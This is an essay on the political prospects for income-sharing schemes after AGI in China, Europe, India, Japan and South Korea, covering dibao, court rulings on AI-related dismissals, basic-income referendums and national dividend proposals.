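The third place is the least certain. Trump, Altman and Sanders all support some public stake in AI, but they disagree about whether companies should have to give it up, how large it should be, and who would vote the shares. A small, non-voting stake that companies gave voluntarily could pass soon, but it would pay almost nothing at first.

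Mass displacement would change which plans are most likely to pass. Workfare and wage insurance would lose their purpose as jobs disappeared, while a dividend would grow with the companies funding it. The vote of March 2020 suggests that Congress would also send cash quickly in an emergency, though what happened the following year suggests that the payments might not last. Bores's trigger offers a way around this, because a law passed while most people still had jobs would start paying without another vote. A later Congress could still repeal it or pay less than it promised, as Alaska's legislature has done with its dividend.

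## Which plans could be adopted in China?

Very few people would have to agree for China to adopt a plan to share income after AGI. The Communist Party's Politburo, under Xi Jinping, sets the direction of policy, and the State Council, China's central government, turns it into five-year plans and directives. The National People's Congress approves nearly everything it receives. Local governments then run most social programmes and pay much of the cost, often after a trial in a few cities.

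China's leaders face no competitive elections, but they still worry about unrest. In an experiment reported in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu wrote to 2,103 county governments online, asking for help getting social assistance. About a third answered a plain request, and more answered when the message hinted at a protest or a complaint to higher officials. Xu, Walker and Yang, in *Poor and Lazy*, add that the government cannot risk alienating much of the middle class, whose taxes would have to pay for more generous support. But a plan can go ahead without majority support, so party doctrine and the leadership's spending choices matter more than polls.

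### A minimum income for the poor

China's minimum income program, dibao, began nationwide in cities in 1999 and in the countryside in 2007. Each local government sets an income line and tops up households below it. In 2014 the average urban line was 336 yuan per person a month, about $55 at the time. With that line, a family of three with a monthly income of 600 yuan would have received 408 yuan.

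*Universal Basic Income: A Working Paper* (Zheng, Guerriero and colleagues, 2017), published by the United Nations Development Programme in China, describes a cash benefit that often missed the poor. It cites an estimate that in 2009 about 86% of rural recipients had incomes above the local eligibility line before they got the money, while 89% of those who should have qualified received nothing. An earlier urban study put these figures at 43% and 71%. Local officials had wide discretion and little money, and migrants registered elsewhere could not easily claim in the city where they worked. The Basic Income Earth Network reports on a student paper by Harry Lv and Benjamin Yang that also describes a "cliff effect", in which a small rise in earnings can suddenly end the benefit.

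Dibao has also shrunk, from some 66 million recipients in 2015 to about 40 million in 2023. Zheng and colleagues attribute the early part of the fall to better targeting and to pensions that lifted some urban households above the eligibility line.

Officials expect people who receive benefits to work if they can. A national regulation of 2014 required counties to cut or stop payments to anyone who refused three suitable jobs in a row without good reason. Xu and colleagues date benefit sanctions to 2019, when the legislature's standing committee also proposed "ideological and cultural education" for people unwilling to work. That October, two years before Xi warned about "welfarism", the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, ran an article headed "Support the poor not the lazy".

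Many citizens share this view. In the World Values Survey of the 2000s, almost six in ten Chinese respondents called laziness the main cause of poverty, and only the United States, the Philippines and Puerto Rico had higher shares. In 2019, Xu and colleagues asked a non-representative online sample of 2,449 middle-class people what causes poverty. Most chose laziness when the only other option was unfairness, but most chose "modern progress" when given a longer list.

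The second answer matters for AGI because people who lose their jobs to machines are casualties of modern progress. Respondents who blamed laziness also trusted government policy more than others did. The survey doesn't show whether they got the idea from officials, but if they did, a change in the official line could change many of their minds.

### Employment first

The government has so far responded to AI by trying to keep people in work. On 23 October 2026 the State Council published guidelines with 18 tasks in six areas, which Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) summarises. Most of the tasks concern creating jobs, training workers and watching for risks. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language summary, only one is about adapting income distribution to AI.

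Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that the State Council wants firms to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous, and wants officials to manage how fast it spreads in labour-intensive industries. The council also encourages companies to warn staff before a large rollout and help them move to new roles. It says displaced workers should get counselling, training and prompt unemployment benefits. Neither news agency mentions a new cash payment.

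A labour ministry official had promised this emphasis two weeks earlier. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that the government had recognised 72 new occupations in five years, including AI trainer, and 11 more since January.

Chinese courts have made it more expensive to replace a worker with AI. In a Guangzhou case, a company abolished the job of a graphic designer named Wei, who had worked there for more than three years, and argued that AI could do the work. Chinese law allows dismissal, with compensation, when "objective circumstances" change so much that neither side can carry out the contract. The company paid Wei about 41,000 yuan on that basis. The courts held that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not a change in objective circumstances, and awarded Wei about 35,000 yuan more.

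The ruling does not ban such dismissals. In China National Radio's *Judge Explains Why an "AI Replacement" Dismissal Was Unlawful* (2026), the judge, Chen Shiyuan, says that courts must decide case by case. An employer could win by showing that AI taking over the work was unforeseeable and beyond its control, that the job had permanently lost its function, and that neither retraining nor a transfer could save the contract. Wei's employer, by contrast, still needed designers. Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* reports an award of 260,000 yuan in Hangzhou and a similar ruling in Beijing, and contrasts them with French law, which lists technological change among the valid grounds for dismissal.

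These rulings make employers bear part of the cost of displacement, which suits a state whose constitution makes work a right. But after AGI an employer might have no other job to offer, so part of the judge's test would be easy to meet. The rulings also do nothing for people who are never hired. Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, notes that the country's top leaders are pushing AI adoption during a sluggish economy.

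### The debate over sharing AI's output

Chinese writers have discussed quite openly how to distribute the wealth AI creates. In November 2026 Feng Ji, producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, proposed in an essay that the state collect a public dividend from the extra wealth AI creates and divide it equally per person. He argued that AI is built on thousands of years of shared civilisation, so everyone is born holding founding shares in it, and he closed with a reference to the *Communist Manifesto*.

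Shared knowledge was also the most popular reason for sharing in the 64-country dialogue. Guancha's *Who Owns the Wealth?* (2026), a reply on a nationalist news site in Shanghai, accepts the moral force of this argument but adds that companies supplied chips, engineers and capital, and took the risk. Its main objection, which comes from the left, is that if a few firms own the models and everyone else lives on a monthly payment, the owners stay in charge and use welfare to keep society quiet. It therefore calls for universal shareholding, through pensions and public investment funds, in addition to dividends.

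A research group at the Pangoal Institution, a Beijing think tank, combines these ideas in Yicai's *Distribution Is the Key to Where an AI Society Goes* (2026). Its three-layer plan starts with free services such as health care and education, then adds a regular cash dividend for every citizen, paid from the returns on a public fund that holds shares in AI firms, computing infrastructure and their suppliers. The group doubts that every country should start with the fund. It recommends that economies with large industrial workforces under pressure from AI put basic services and help for displaced workers first, and reserves funds and capital taxes for economies at the frontier of AI. China fits both descriptions, so the plan doesn't settle where Beijing should begin.

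Opponents of unconditional cash mostly repeat the argument that it encourages idleness. In *AI's Rapid Growth Calls for a New Social Balance*, Li Wenlong (2026) proposes taxing commercial AI that replaces workers on a large scale, while giving tax relief to research. The revenue would fund retraining and a safety net that does not "support the lazy", because he thinks overgenerous benefits breed inertia. Liu Enzhi, of Tsinghua University's School of Marxism, made a similar argument to Yicai Global, favouring a stable income for affected workers "during the transition period".

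Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists, takes a position between the camps. He told reporters in *Will Pay Rises Get Harder in the AI Age?* (2026) that AI could support steadily rising wages across society. In *Embracing AI Means Investing in People* (2026), he argues that China has to share productivity gains as they arrive and should have the institutions for this in place before the shock. His plan depends on service jobs that machines do badly, so it would no longer work after AGI.

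Party theorists disagree about whether AI brings communism closer. Chen Mingsheng (2024) thinks it does in *Artificial Intelligence, Changes in the Mode of Production and Common Prosperity*. He expects machines to become the main producers of wealth and public ownership to gain a competitive advantage. A basic income, or something like it, would then gradually become necessary, legitimate and feasible. His article appeared in *Studies on Marxism*, a leading party-approved journal, so the idea is at least permissible.

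Within months, the same journal published two articles that leaned the other way. Gong Yongdan (2025), in *The Western Left's Digital Reconstruction of Communism*, attacked the belief that technology alone will bring about communism, including the idea of "fully automated luxury communism", and insisted on the party's leadership. Yu Tianyu (2025), in *Rethinking Marx's Labour Theory of Value*, argued that AI is itself a product of human labour and that only labour creates value. Officials can use Yu's argument to defend the constitutional rule of distribution according to work, because it treats labour as the source of whatever machines produce.

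Ownership may be the harder problem. The Fudan University economist Kou Zonglai said readers could take his essay *AI Has Arrived, Can Communism Be Far Behind?* (2018) as science fiction. He concluded that work could become a pleasure instead of a burden, as Marx hoped, only once society had resolved the conflict between social production and private ownership. China's leading AI developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, are private companies.

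### Money that already comes without work

Several Chinese payments already reach people whether or not they work.

| Payment | Who gets it | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huaidi village, from 1995 | Residents | 1,500 yuan a year | Collectively held land rights |
| Macau's Wealth Partaking Scheme, from 2008 | Permanent residents; other residents get 60% | 9,000 patacas in 2016, about 7,700 yuan | Mainly gambling |
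| Residents' pension | People over 60 without an employee pension | At least 143 yuan a month in 2025 | Mostly taxes |
| Childcare subsidy, from 2025 | Families, for each child under three | 3,600 yuan a year | Mostly the central budget |

Macau's scheme is the closest to a basic income. According to Zheng and colleagues, the city's government introduced it in response to social unrest and presented it first as help with inflation, then as a share in economic growth. Researchers thought it unnecessary once the economy recovered, but it was popular and the payments continued. The government must renew it every year, and its funding depends on casinos. Migrant workers, on whom the casinos rely, do not qualify. Macau shows that a Chinese public can grow attached to unconditional cash, though Macau is a small, rich city that makes its own economic policy.

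In Huaidi, on the edge of the northern city of Shijiazhuang, a village leader named Chen Yuxin persuaded residents to give up individual compensation for their land and keep the development rights collectively. The collective used the returns to give everyone a monthly payment and free education, housing and health cover. It never raised the payment, which fell from about 30% of average urban income in 1995 to 5% in 2014. Other villages pay dividends too, and a law on rural collectives that took effect in 2025 recognises members' right to a share of the surplus. The weak point of these schemes is deciding who counts as a member. In the Pearl River Delta, villages that live on factory rents have often refused dividends to women who married outsiders.

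A far larger transfer of capital has gone to pensions. In 2017 the State Council ordered large state-owned firms to hand 10% of their state-held equity to social security funds, and by the end of 2020 centrally controlled firms and banks had transferred shares worth 1.68 trillion yuan. Beijing needed no new tax and paid nobody for the shares, whereas Bernie Sanders's plan would have to take stock from private owners. The returns support pensions that people earned by working, so the transfer suits people who think income should be deserved. Paying the returns to people who have never had a job would be a further step.

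Cui Zhiyuan, a political economist at Tsinghua University, proposed that step in 2016. The state would pay out half the profits of centrally controlled non-financial firms as a dividend to everyone and invest the other half in a Chinese People's Permanent Trust Fund, which resembles Alaska's fund in name and purpose. Zheng and colleagues estimated the first year's payment at about 10 yuan, enough for a bowl of noodles. Cui expected the payment to support the poor after about a decade of growth.

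Even a much bolder version would pay people little today. Non-financial state firms made a little over 4 trillion yuan before tax in 2024, which would give each person about 250 yuan a month if the firms paid out all of it. The payments would grow after AGI only if the state owned the companies that gained from AGI. The state already holds 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary, but that stake gives it a board seat and almost no income.

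### Doctrine or money?

UNDP researchers have twice estimated the cost of a basic income for China. The last row below assumes a higher payment for the whole population, equal to the average urban dibao line in 2023.

| Estimate | Monthly payment | Yearly cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2014 data | 336 yuan for urban adults, 231 for rural adults | 3.47 trillion yuan | 5.46% of GDP |
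| UNDP, 2020 | 267 yuan for everyone | 4.5 trillion yuan | A quarter of fiscal revenue |
| Urban dibao line of 2023 | 786 yuan for everyone | 13.3 trillion yuan | About 10% of 2024 GDP |

Zheng and colleagues also wrongly put their figure at almost half of government spending. The governments' main budgets came to about 15 trillion yuan in 2014, so the share was under a quarter. UNDP's *Universal Basic Income in China* (2020) judged a national scheme financially unfeasible because it would cost 25 times as much as dibao, and recommended strengthening existing programmes and running local pilots. It expected recipients to keep working and save the money, as the people surveyed in Tianjin said they would.

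If AGI doubled output and prices stayed the same, a payment that costs 10% of GDP now would cost 5%. Whether the government could afford it would still depend on what else it wanted to buy. If it could, the obstacle might be doctrine, or habits of spending and control that have little to do with beliefs about work.

Local debt explains much of why dibao pays so little. Counties and cities fund a good part of it, and their revenue from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. Officially, they had 14.3 trillion yuan of hidden debt at the end of 2023. But the central government owed only about a quarter of GDP in 2024 and could have borrowed to pay households directly, so local governments' lack of money cannot explain why it didn't.

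China's growth model better explains that choice. Leaders have long favoured factories, infrastructure and technology over household income, and households consume only about 40% of what the country produces. The essayist Xi Chunying argues in Huxiu's *The Biggest Question of Political Economy in the AI Age* (2026) that China has not turned its technological success into household income and spending. When Beijing tried to raise consumption in 2025, it put 300 billion yuan into discounts for people who traded in old cars and appliances. The discounts helped only people who bought something, and they kept factories busy.

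Household registration better explains who misses out on benefits than why China has no universal payment. Officials in a rich city have reason to refuse migrants a generous local benefit, because it would attract more of them. A uniform national payment avoids this problem. For example, parents claim the childcare subsidy where their child is registered and get the same amount wherever they live.

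Fear of unrest has led the government to expand cash aid, but also to keep it selective. When state firms laid off nearly 30 million workers around the turn of the century, officials raised the number of urban dibao recipients from 11.7 million in 2001 to about 22 million two years later. The state had promised those workers jobs for life and turned to cash when it could not keep the promise. This is the closest Chinese precedent for job losses from AGI, though in that case the economy soon created millions of private jobs. Pan argued in *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020) that officials also use dibao to watch and placate people they regard as a threat, such as former prisoners. A payment to everyone would take that tool away from them.

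Doctrine best explains who is denied income without a work requirement. Beijing gives unconditional cash to infants and old people, who aren't expected to work, and the law lets villagers draw income from what they own together. A healthy adult with no job and no property gets dibao, which comes with pressure to work. Debt and the preference for investment can explain why payments are small, but not why these adults are denied unconditional support.

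Beijing can also drop a doctrine quickly. Until the end of 2015 it punished most urban couples for having a second child, and ten years later it was paying families to have a third. The leadership changed its mind because births were falling, after decades of complaints had failed to persuade it. Mass job losses could change its view of welfare too, if leaders came to see joblessness as permanent, but the October 2026 guidelines treat it as a transitional problem.

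### What could pass by 2030

The ranking below covers national schemes during the current five-year plan, which ends in 2030. It assumes that Xi or someone with similar views is in charge.

| Rank | Scheme | Nearest Chinese precedent | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workfare | Dibao's work rules | After AGI, a lack of jobs |
| 2 | More free public services | A free year of preschool, from 2025 | Local budgets and household registration |
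| 3 | Job guarantee | Subsidised public posts for people who struggle to find work | Finding useful work on a large scale |
| 4 | Wage insurance | Unemployment insurance | Many migrants are not insured |
| 5 | Capital dividend | State shares in pension funds | Private ownership of AI, and fear of idleness |
| 6 | Shorter working week | The 40-hour week, from 1995 | Employers who ignore the existing limit |
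| 7 | Participation income | None nationally | Deciding what counts as a contribution |
| 8 | UBI large enough to live on | Macau's much smaller payment | Doctrine and cost together |

A job guarantee ranks higher in China than in the United States because the state can order its own firms to hire and can cite the constitution to justify the policy. Local governments would still have to supervise the jobs and pay for many of them, so a partial guarantee for older or long-term unemployed workers is more likely than one for everyone.

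Mass displacement of workers would improve the capital dividend's chances of adoption more than any other plan's. The dividend could begin inside the pension system, with the government moving more state-held shares into funds that pay people over 60, and reach younger adults as their job prospects disappeared. The usual first step would be pilots in a few cities, and the government could avoid calling the payment a basic income.

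A participation income might rise for a less attractive reason, since officials could count political loyalty as a contribution.

Keeping a scheme could be harder than adopting it. Alaskans could vote to protect their fund, and Americans who lose benefits can sue. Chinese citizens could not vote out a government that cut their dividend, and their courts answer to the party. Their protection would be the leadership's fear of unrest if the money stopped.

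## Which plans could pass in Europe, India, Japan and South Korea?

Voters in Switzerland and the German city-state of Hamburg rejected unconditional cash in referendums. Politicians in India, Japan and South Korea have introduced smaller payments without a referendum, and several of these have spread. These decisions are evidence of how much the belief that income should come from work constrains governments.

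### Two votes against basic income

On 5 June 2016, 76.9% of Swiss voters rejected an unconditional basic income. All 26 cantons voted against it, according to European Sources Online's *Basic income plan clearly rejected by Swiss voters* (2016). Campaigners had collected more than 125,000 signatures for a new article in the constitution. In the translation BIEN published, the article promised an income that would let people "live in a dignified manner and participate in public life". It left the amount and the funding to parliament. The campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child, according to *Swiss say 'no thanks' to basic income for all* (2016).

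The Swiss Federal Council's summary, *“Unconditional basic income” popular initiative*, predicted that a basic income would lead fewer people to choose to work, worsening a labour shortage, and would require spending cuts or higher taxes. Burmeister and Otti (2016), in *Swiss voters overwhelming reject basic income proposal*, reported that the proposal failed mainly because its financing was unclear.

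The two objections were connected. In 2014 the government estimated the yearly cost at 208 billion francs. It assumed that 128 billion would come from workers giving up the first 2,500 francs of their monthly pay and 55 billion from benefits that the payment replaced, leaving 25 billion to find. On this model, a cleaner who earned 2,400 francs a month would have 2,500 whether she worked or not, so a voter with no moral view about idleness could still expect her to quit. AGI would remove the labour shortage, but it would also remove most of the funding, because three-fifths of it came from wages.

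Religion does not explain the cantonal results well. Support was highest, at just over a third, in Basel-Stadt, Jura and Geneva. Jura is historically Catholic, while Basel-Stadt and Geneva, Calvin's city, are historically Protestant. This comparison is cruder than Basten and Betz's along the old border, because whole cantons differ in many ways besides religion.

On 12 October 2025, Hamburg voted on whether to test a basic income on about 2,000 residents for three years. Voters rejected the proposal by 62.7% to 37.3%, on a turnout of 43.7%, according to the official count (Statistikamt Nord, 2025). The same voters approved stricter climate targets by 53.2% to 46.8%. Mehr Demokratie (2025), which campaigns for direct democracy, lists a single association behind the pilot and an alliance that included environmental groups behind the climate proposal.

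Opponents in Hamburg made the moral argument openly. *Überparteilicher Wahlaufruf*, a cross-party appeal from the north German employers' association AGA, told voters that "work is participation" and that everyone should contribute what they can. It called the payment a reward for working less or not at all. The Swiss campaigners had wanted an income so that people could participate without a wage, so the two sides disagreed about what participation means. The appeal also pointed out that Hamburg has no power to introduce a basic income, and called the test an expensive waste for that reason. Some voters may have rejected the pilot only on those grounds. But voters also rejected it even though recipients in the private German trial had kept working, according to results reported six months earlier.

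### Tighter rules in Italy and Germany

The Five Star Movement and the League introduced Italy's "citizenship income" in 2019, only for poor households. It paid a single person with no other income up to €780 a month, including help with rent, and recipients who could work had to sign an agreement to look for a job. Giorgia Meloni, whose party voted against it, called it "state methadone". After she became prime minister, her government, which included the League, replaced it in a decree that the cabinet adopted on Labour Day 2023.

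Under the decree, households with a child, a disabled member or someone aged 60 or over could claim a new allowance, while other adults under 60 could get €350 a month for up to a year if they attended training. In July 2023 the social security agency told 169,000 households by text message that their payments had stopped. The scheme's name may have hurt it, because it implied a right of citizenship while the law contained work rules that officials struggled to enforce. The change also saved the government money, so the episode does not show whether the work norm or the budget mattered more.

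Germany's reform separates reciprocity from saving money more clearly. In 2023 a centre-left government introduced the *Bürgergeld*, or citizen's benefit, which was more lenient to claimants than its predecessor. The coalition that Friedrich Merz formed in 2025 renamed the benefit and tightened its rules. Claimants who miss a third appointment can lose their whole living allowance, and the state can stop paying their rent if they still do not appear. Merz's party argued that the old rules were unfair to people who work and pay for the benefit. The change was mostly about reciprocity, since it could hardly affect the budget. The savings forecast in the bill were less than €100 million a year, from a programme that costs about €50 billion. In 2023 officials cut payments about 16,000 times for refusing work or training, when roughly four million claimants were fit for work.

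German law also limits how far the norm can go. In 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state may require claimants to cooperate, but that human dignity entitles them to a minimum existence. It struck down most cuts of more than 30%, but said a complete cut could be justified when someone refuses, without good reason, a real job that would support them. If no such jobs existed after AGI, this exception would never apply. The state would then owe a minimum income to everyone in need, though this would be a means-tested benefit, not a UBI.

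### What British ministers have said

In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that the work and pensions department was not considering a UBI as an alternative to the present system (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Basic Income*, 2025). Early in 2026 Jason Stockwood, the investment minister and a former technology investor, sounded more open to the idea. He said the government would have to "soft-land those industries that go away" because of AI, with "some sort of UBI" and lifelong learning (Fortune, 2026).

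The government's official position did not follow his. UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026) gives another minister's full reply to a question about AI job losses on 8 September 2026. He listed a research institute on the economics of AI, free AI training with a target of 10 million workers by 2030, and work placements for young people under a job guarantee, but mentioned no new payment. In July, Big Issue's *Could Andy Burnham introduce a universal basic income?* (2026) had asked whether Burnham's past interest in a universal basic income would carry over into government, and noted that critics thought it expensive and bad for the incentive to work.

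In November the British government backed a review by Alan Milburn, a former Labour minister, called *From a Welfare State to a Working State*. *A Working State Needs a Basic Income* (Lee, 2026) describes the review's main offer to young people as a means-tested Youth Allowance in exchange for obligations. Milburn also wants to limit the share of young people outside employment, education and training to 5%. Lee objects that a benefit which shrinks as earnings rise still penalises progress, and that "employment, education and training" leaves out much of what young people contribute. The second objection matters more after AGI, because governments could no longer meet a target for jobs.

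Some polls have found large majorities in Britain and Lithuania for a form of basic income, but no European country has adopted one.

### India: a right to work, then cash for women

In 2005 India's parliament gave every rural household a legal right to 100 days of paid manual work a year. If officials could not provide work within 15 days, they owed the applicant an unemployment allowance. Households that took part averaged about 50 days, and wages often came late. In December 2025 Parliament replaced the law, over opposition protests, with one that promises 125 days. The new law also lets the central government set each state's allocation in advance, makes most states pay 40% of the cost, and allows a pause of up to 60 days in the farming season, when employers want labourers. States must pay for any work beyond the allocation themselves. These costs give poorer states a reason not to provide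 all the promised days.

Indian state governments have begun paying women directly. Madhya Pradesh started with ₹1,000 a month in 2023 and Maharashtra with ₹1,500, about $18, in 2024. Recipients must usually be adult women below an income limit, but they do not have to work or look for work. PRS Legislative Research, an Indian think tank, counted two states with such schemes in 2022–23 and twelve in 2025–26, at a cost of ₹1.68 trillion. That is nearly twice the ₹860 billion the central government budgeted for guaranteed work that year.

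India's finance ministry had already made a case for a basic income. Its Economic Survey for 2016–17 devoted a chapter to the idea, framed as a conversation with Mahatma Gandhi. The chapter quoted his refusal to give "a free meal to a healthy person who has not worked", and replied that inheritance already gives the rich income without work, so it is odd to worry only about the poor. It estimated that paying ₹7,620 a year to three-quarters of the population would cost 4.9% of GDP, and suggested that starting with women would halve the cost. No government adopted the plan, but the states ended up with something like the cheaper version for women.

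Women's unpaid work helps to explain why India's cash payments grew despite the right to a job. Tamil Nadu calls its payment an entitlement and presents it as recognition of housework. This answers the objection that people should give something in return for the money, and officials do not have to check what recipients do. But women also work more than half of the days in the job scheme, so it would be wrong to say that the cash went only to people who could not take the jobs.

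Electoral credit probably matters more. An Indian state's ruling party can put its name on a monthly transfer and send it to millions of bank accounts within weeks, whereas a job scheme needs sites, supervisors and money from the central government. In 2022 Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned against the politics of handouts, which he called *revdi* after a sweet given out at festivals. His party then introduced monthly transfers in Madhya Pradesh and led the coalition that introduced them in Maharashtra, and it won the elections that followed in both states. Cash does not guarantee victory, as the government of Andhra Pradesh lost heavily in 2024 after years of generous transfers. But once most large parties have offered such payments, few will campaign to end them.

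### South Korea: payments that say "basic income"

South Korea's constitution makes work a duty, as China's does, and its welfare state developed around employment. Yet Lee Jae Myung, who became president in 2025, built much of his career on payments with no work test. As governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, he introduced a youth basic income in 2019 that pays every 24-year-old 1 million won a year (about $750) in a local currency, regardless of income.

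Choi (2026), in *Gyeonggi Youth Basic Income*, reports that the province is cutting its share of the cost from 70% to 30% next year, leaving the rest to the municipalities. Even so, 25 of the 31 have chosen to take part, two are undecided and four have refused, citing the budget. One of the four is Seongnam, where Lee started an earlier version of the program as mayor. The city had already abolished its ordinance.

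Lee's government now also pays 150,000 won a month, about $112, to residents of shrinking rural counties. *Lee visits southeastern province to inspect pilot basic income scheme* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that 17 of the 69 eligible counties were running the pilot in October and that Lee promised to add more. The money comes as vouchers, so shopkeepers benefit as well as residents. *'Get money moving locally'* (Kim, 2026) describes a plan to tie the payments to local production, services and jobs. The payments already carry a condition, if only that recipients stay in these counties.

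A national version has been harder to agree on. On 11 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, proposed a "national dividend" funded by the extra tax that chipmakers were paying because of the AI boom. He argued that the boom rested on an industrial base "built by the entire nation over the past half-century", according to Asiae's *Presidential Office on Kim Yongbeom's National Dividend Proposal*. This argument fits the view that income should be earned more closely than the argument from shared human knowledge does, because it treats the dividend as late payment for work already done.

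The next day the stock market fell by as much as 5.1%. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026) says that investors were trying to work out what Kim Yongbeom meant, and that shares partly recovered after he ruled out a new levy. Asiae's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* casts doubt on whether he caused the fall, because his post was already public when the market opened higher that morning. The president's office called the idea a personal opinion. The leader of the conservative People Power Party asked whether redistributing company earnings wasn't "something only the Communist Party does". Lee Byung-tae, a business professor who sits on a presidential committee on regulation, told Newspim (2026) that a dividend would violate shareholders' rights.

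The government instead planned a fund for the windfall. Business Standard's *South Korea plans chip windfall fund to back youth, AI investment* (2026) lists its purposes as helping young people find jobs, buy homes and start families, and investing in AI. Then, in early December, the ruling party's chairman proposed a "K-Bonus" for everyone, because real household income had fallen 2.1% in a year while chip exports soared. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) calculates that a fifth of the fund's planned spending for next year is about 7.8 trillion won, or roughly 150,000 won per person. That would match one month of the rural payment, and people would receive it only once. A fiscal researcher, Rhie Sang-min, objected that ministers may move a fifth of the money only between existing programmes, so a new payment would need a supplementary budget. The opposition complained of vote-buying,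 debt and inflation.

In these reports, opponents of the dividend did not mainly argue that people would stop working. The payments are too small for that argument to have much force. Seoul's separate trial pays its recipients more, giving poor households half the gap between their income and 85% of the national median. A conservative mayor began it in 2022 as an alternative to Lee's universal payments. *Seoul’s income trial offers dignity, choice* (Park, 2026) reports a British professor's advice to judge the trial by how much control it gives people over their lives, as well as by employment. South Korea's main parties therefore disagree more over who should get cash than over whether recipients should have to work.

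### Japan: universal for children, conditional for adults

Japan's constitution also makes work a right and an obligation. In April 2020 the government planned to send ¥300,000 to households that had lost income in the pandemic, then dropped the plan within weeks and paid ¥100,000 to every resident. It sent each family's money to the head of the household. South Korea's first pandemic payment also went to households. If Confucian ideas about the family influenced these payments, they affected who received the money rather than whether the state could pay it.

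Japan's payments for children have survived a change of party. A centre-left government introduced a universal child allowance in 2010, and the Liberal Democratic Party attacked it as *baramaki*, or scattering money. An income test returned in 2012. In 2024 the Liberal Democrats, worried about the falling birth rate, abolished the test and extended the allowance to the age of 18.

Japanese voters have been less receptive to cash for adults. In 2020 the economist Heizo Takenaka, a former minister, suggested a basic income of ¥70,000 a month, and critics objected that it would replace pensions and public assistance. The Japan Innovation Party proposed a basic income in its 2021 manifesto. In July 2025 the governing parties promised everyone ¥20,000 and lost their majority in the upper house. Many voters saw the promise as a bribe, and Sanae Takaichi dropped it when she became prime minister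 that October.

Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government, which the Japan Innovation Party supports, has turned to refundable tax credits. Suppose the credit is ¥40,000. Someone who owes ¥10,000 in tax would pay nothing and receive ¥30,000. A person with no earnings would receive the full ¥40,000 if the law lets them claim it, and nothing if the law requires a wage. That rule would decide whether Japan adopts a small guaranteed income or a subsidy for low-paid work.

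### What the lasting payments had in common

| Scheme | Recipients | Presented as | Party support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss basic income | Every resident | A dignified life without a wage | Almost none of the large parties | Rejected, 2016 |
| Italian citizenship income | Poor households | A right of citizenship, with work rules | Five Star, and at first the League | Replaced, 2023 |
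| Indian state payments | Mostly adult women below an income limit | Respect for women | Most large parties | Twelve states by 2025–26 |
| Gyeonggi youth payment | All 24-year-olds | Basic income | Mainly one party | Continues with less provincial money |
| Korean rural payment | Residents of shrinking counties | Reviving the countryside | Mainly one party | Expanding |
| Japanese child allowance | Children | Help for families | Both main camps, in turn | Universal again since 2024 |

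The four surviving schemes go to groups that voters can easily picture, and governments paid for them out of existing budgets or broad contributions. None pays enough to live on. Avoiding the words "basic income" seems to matter less, since both Korean schemes use them. Support from rival parties probably protects a scheme best, and the Korean payments are the least secure in that respect. Gyeonggi's payments also depend on the budgets of local councils, which can each withdraw from the scheme.

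Every payment large enough to replace a job either failed or came with conditions, but those plans were also the expensive ones, so it is hard to tell whether cost or the work norm explains this. Only the German reform isolates the work norm, because it saved too little money for cost to be the main reason.

### What could pass before 2030

| Country or region | Likely | Possible after mass displacement | Unlikely |
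|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Italy and Britain | Training, placements and stricter work rules | Need-based income with the job search waived | UBI large enough to live on |
| India | Larger payments to women | Similar payments to men without work | Guaranteed work on the promised scale |
| Japan | A refundable tax credit | Regular flat payments to adults | A basic income that replaces pensions |
| South Korea | More rural payments, perhaps a one-off bonus | A yearly national dividend | A monthly income that replaces wages |

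Western Europe would find it easiest to pay people after AGI, because its governments already run national minimum incomes and would only have to stop enforcing the work rules. India already makes unconditional payments but has much less money, and the owners of the most valuable AI may be abroad, where India can't tax them. South Korea has companies of its own to tax, but its ruling party admits that two conglomerates account for most of the growth in tax revenue, so a permanent dividend would rise and fall with the price of chips.
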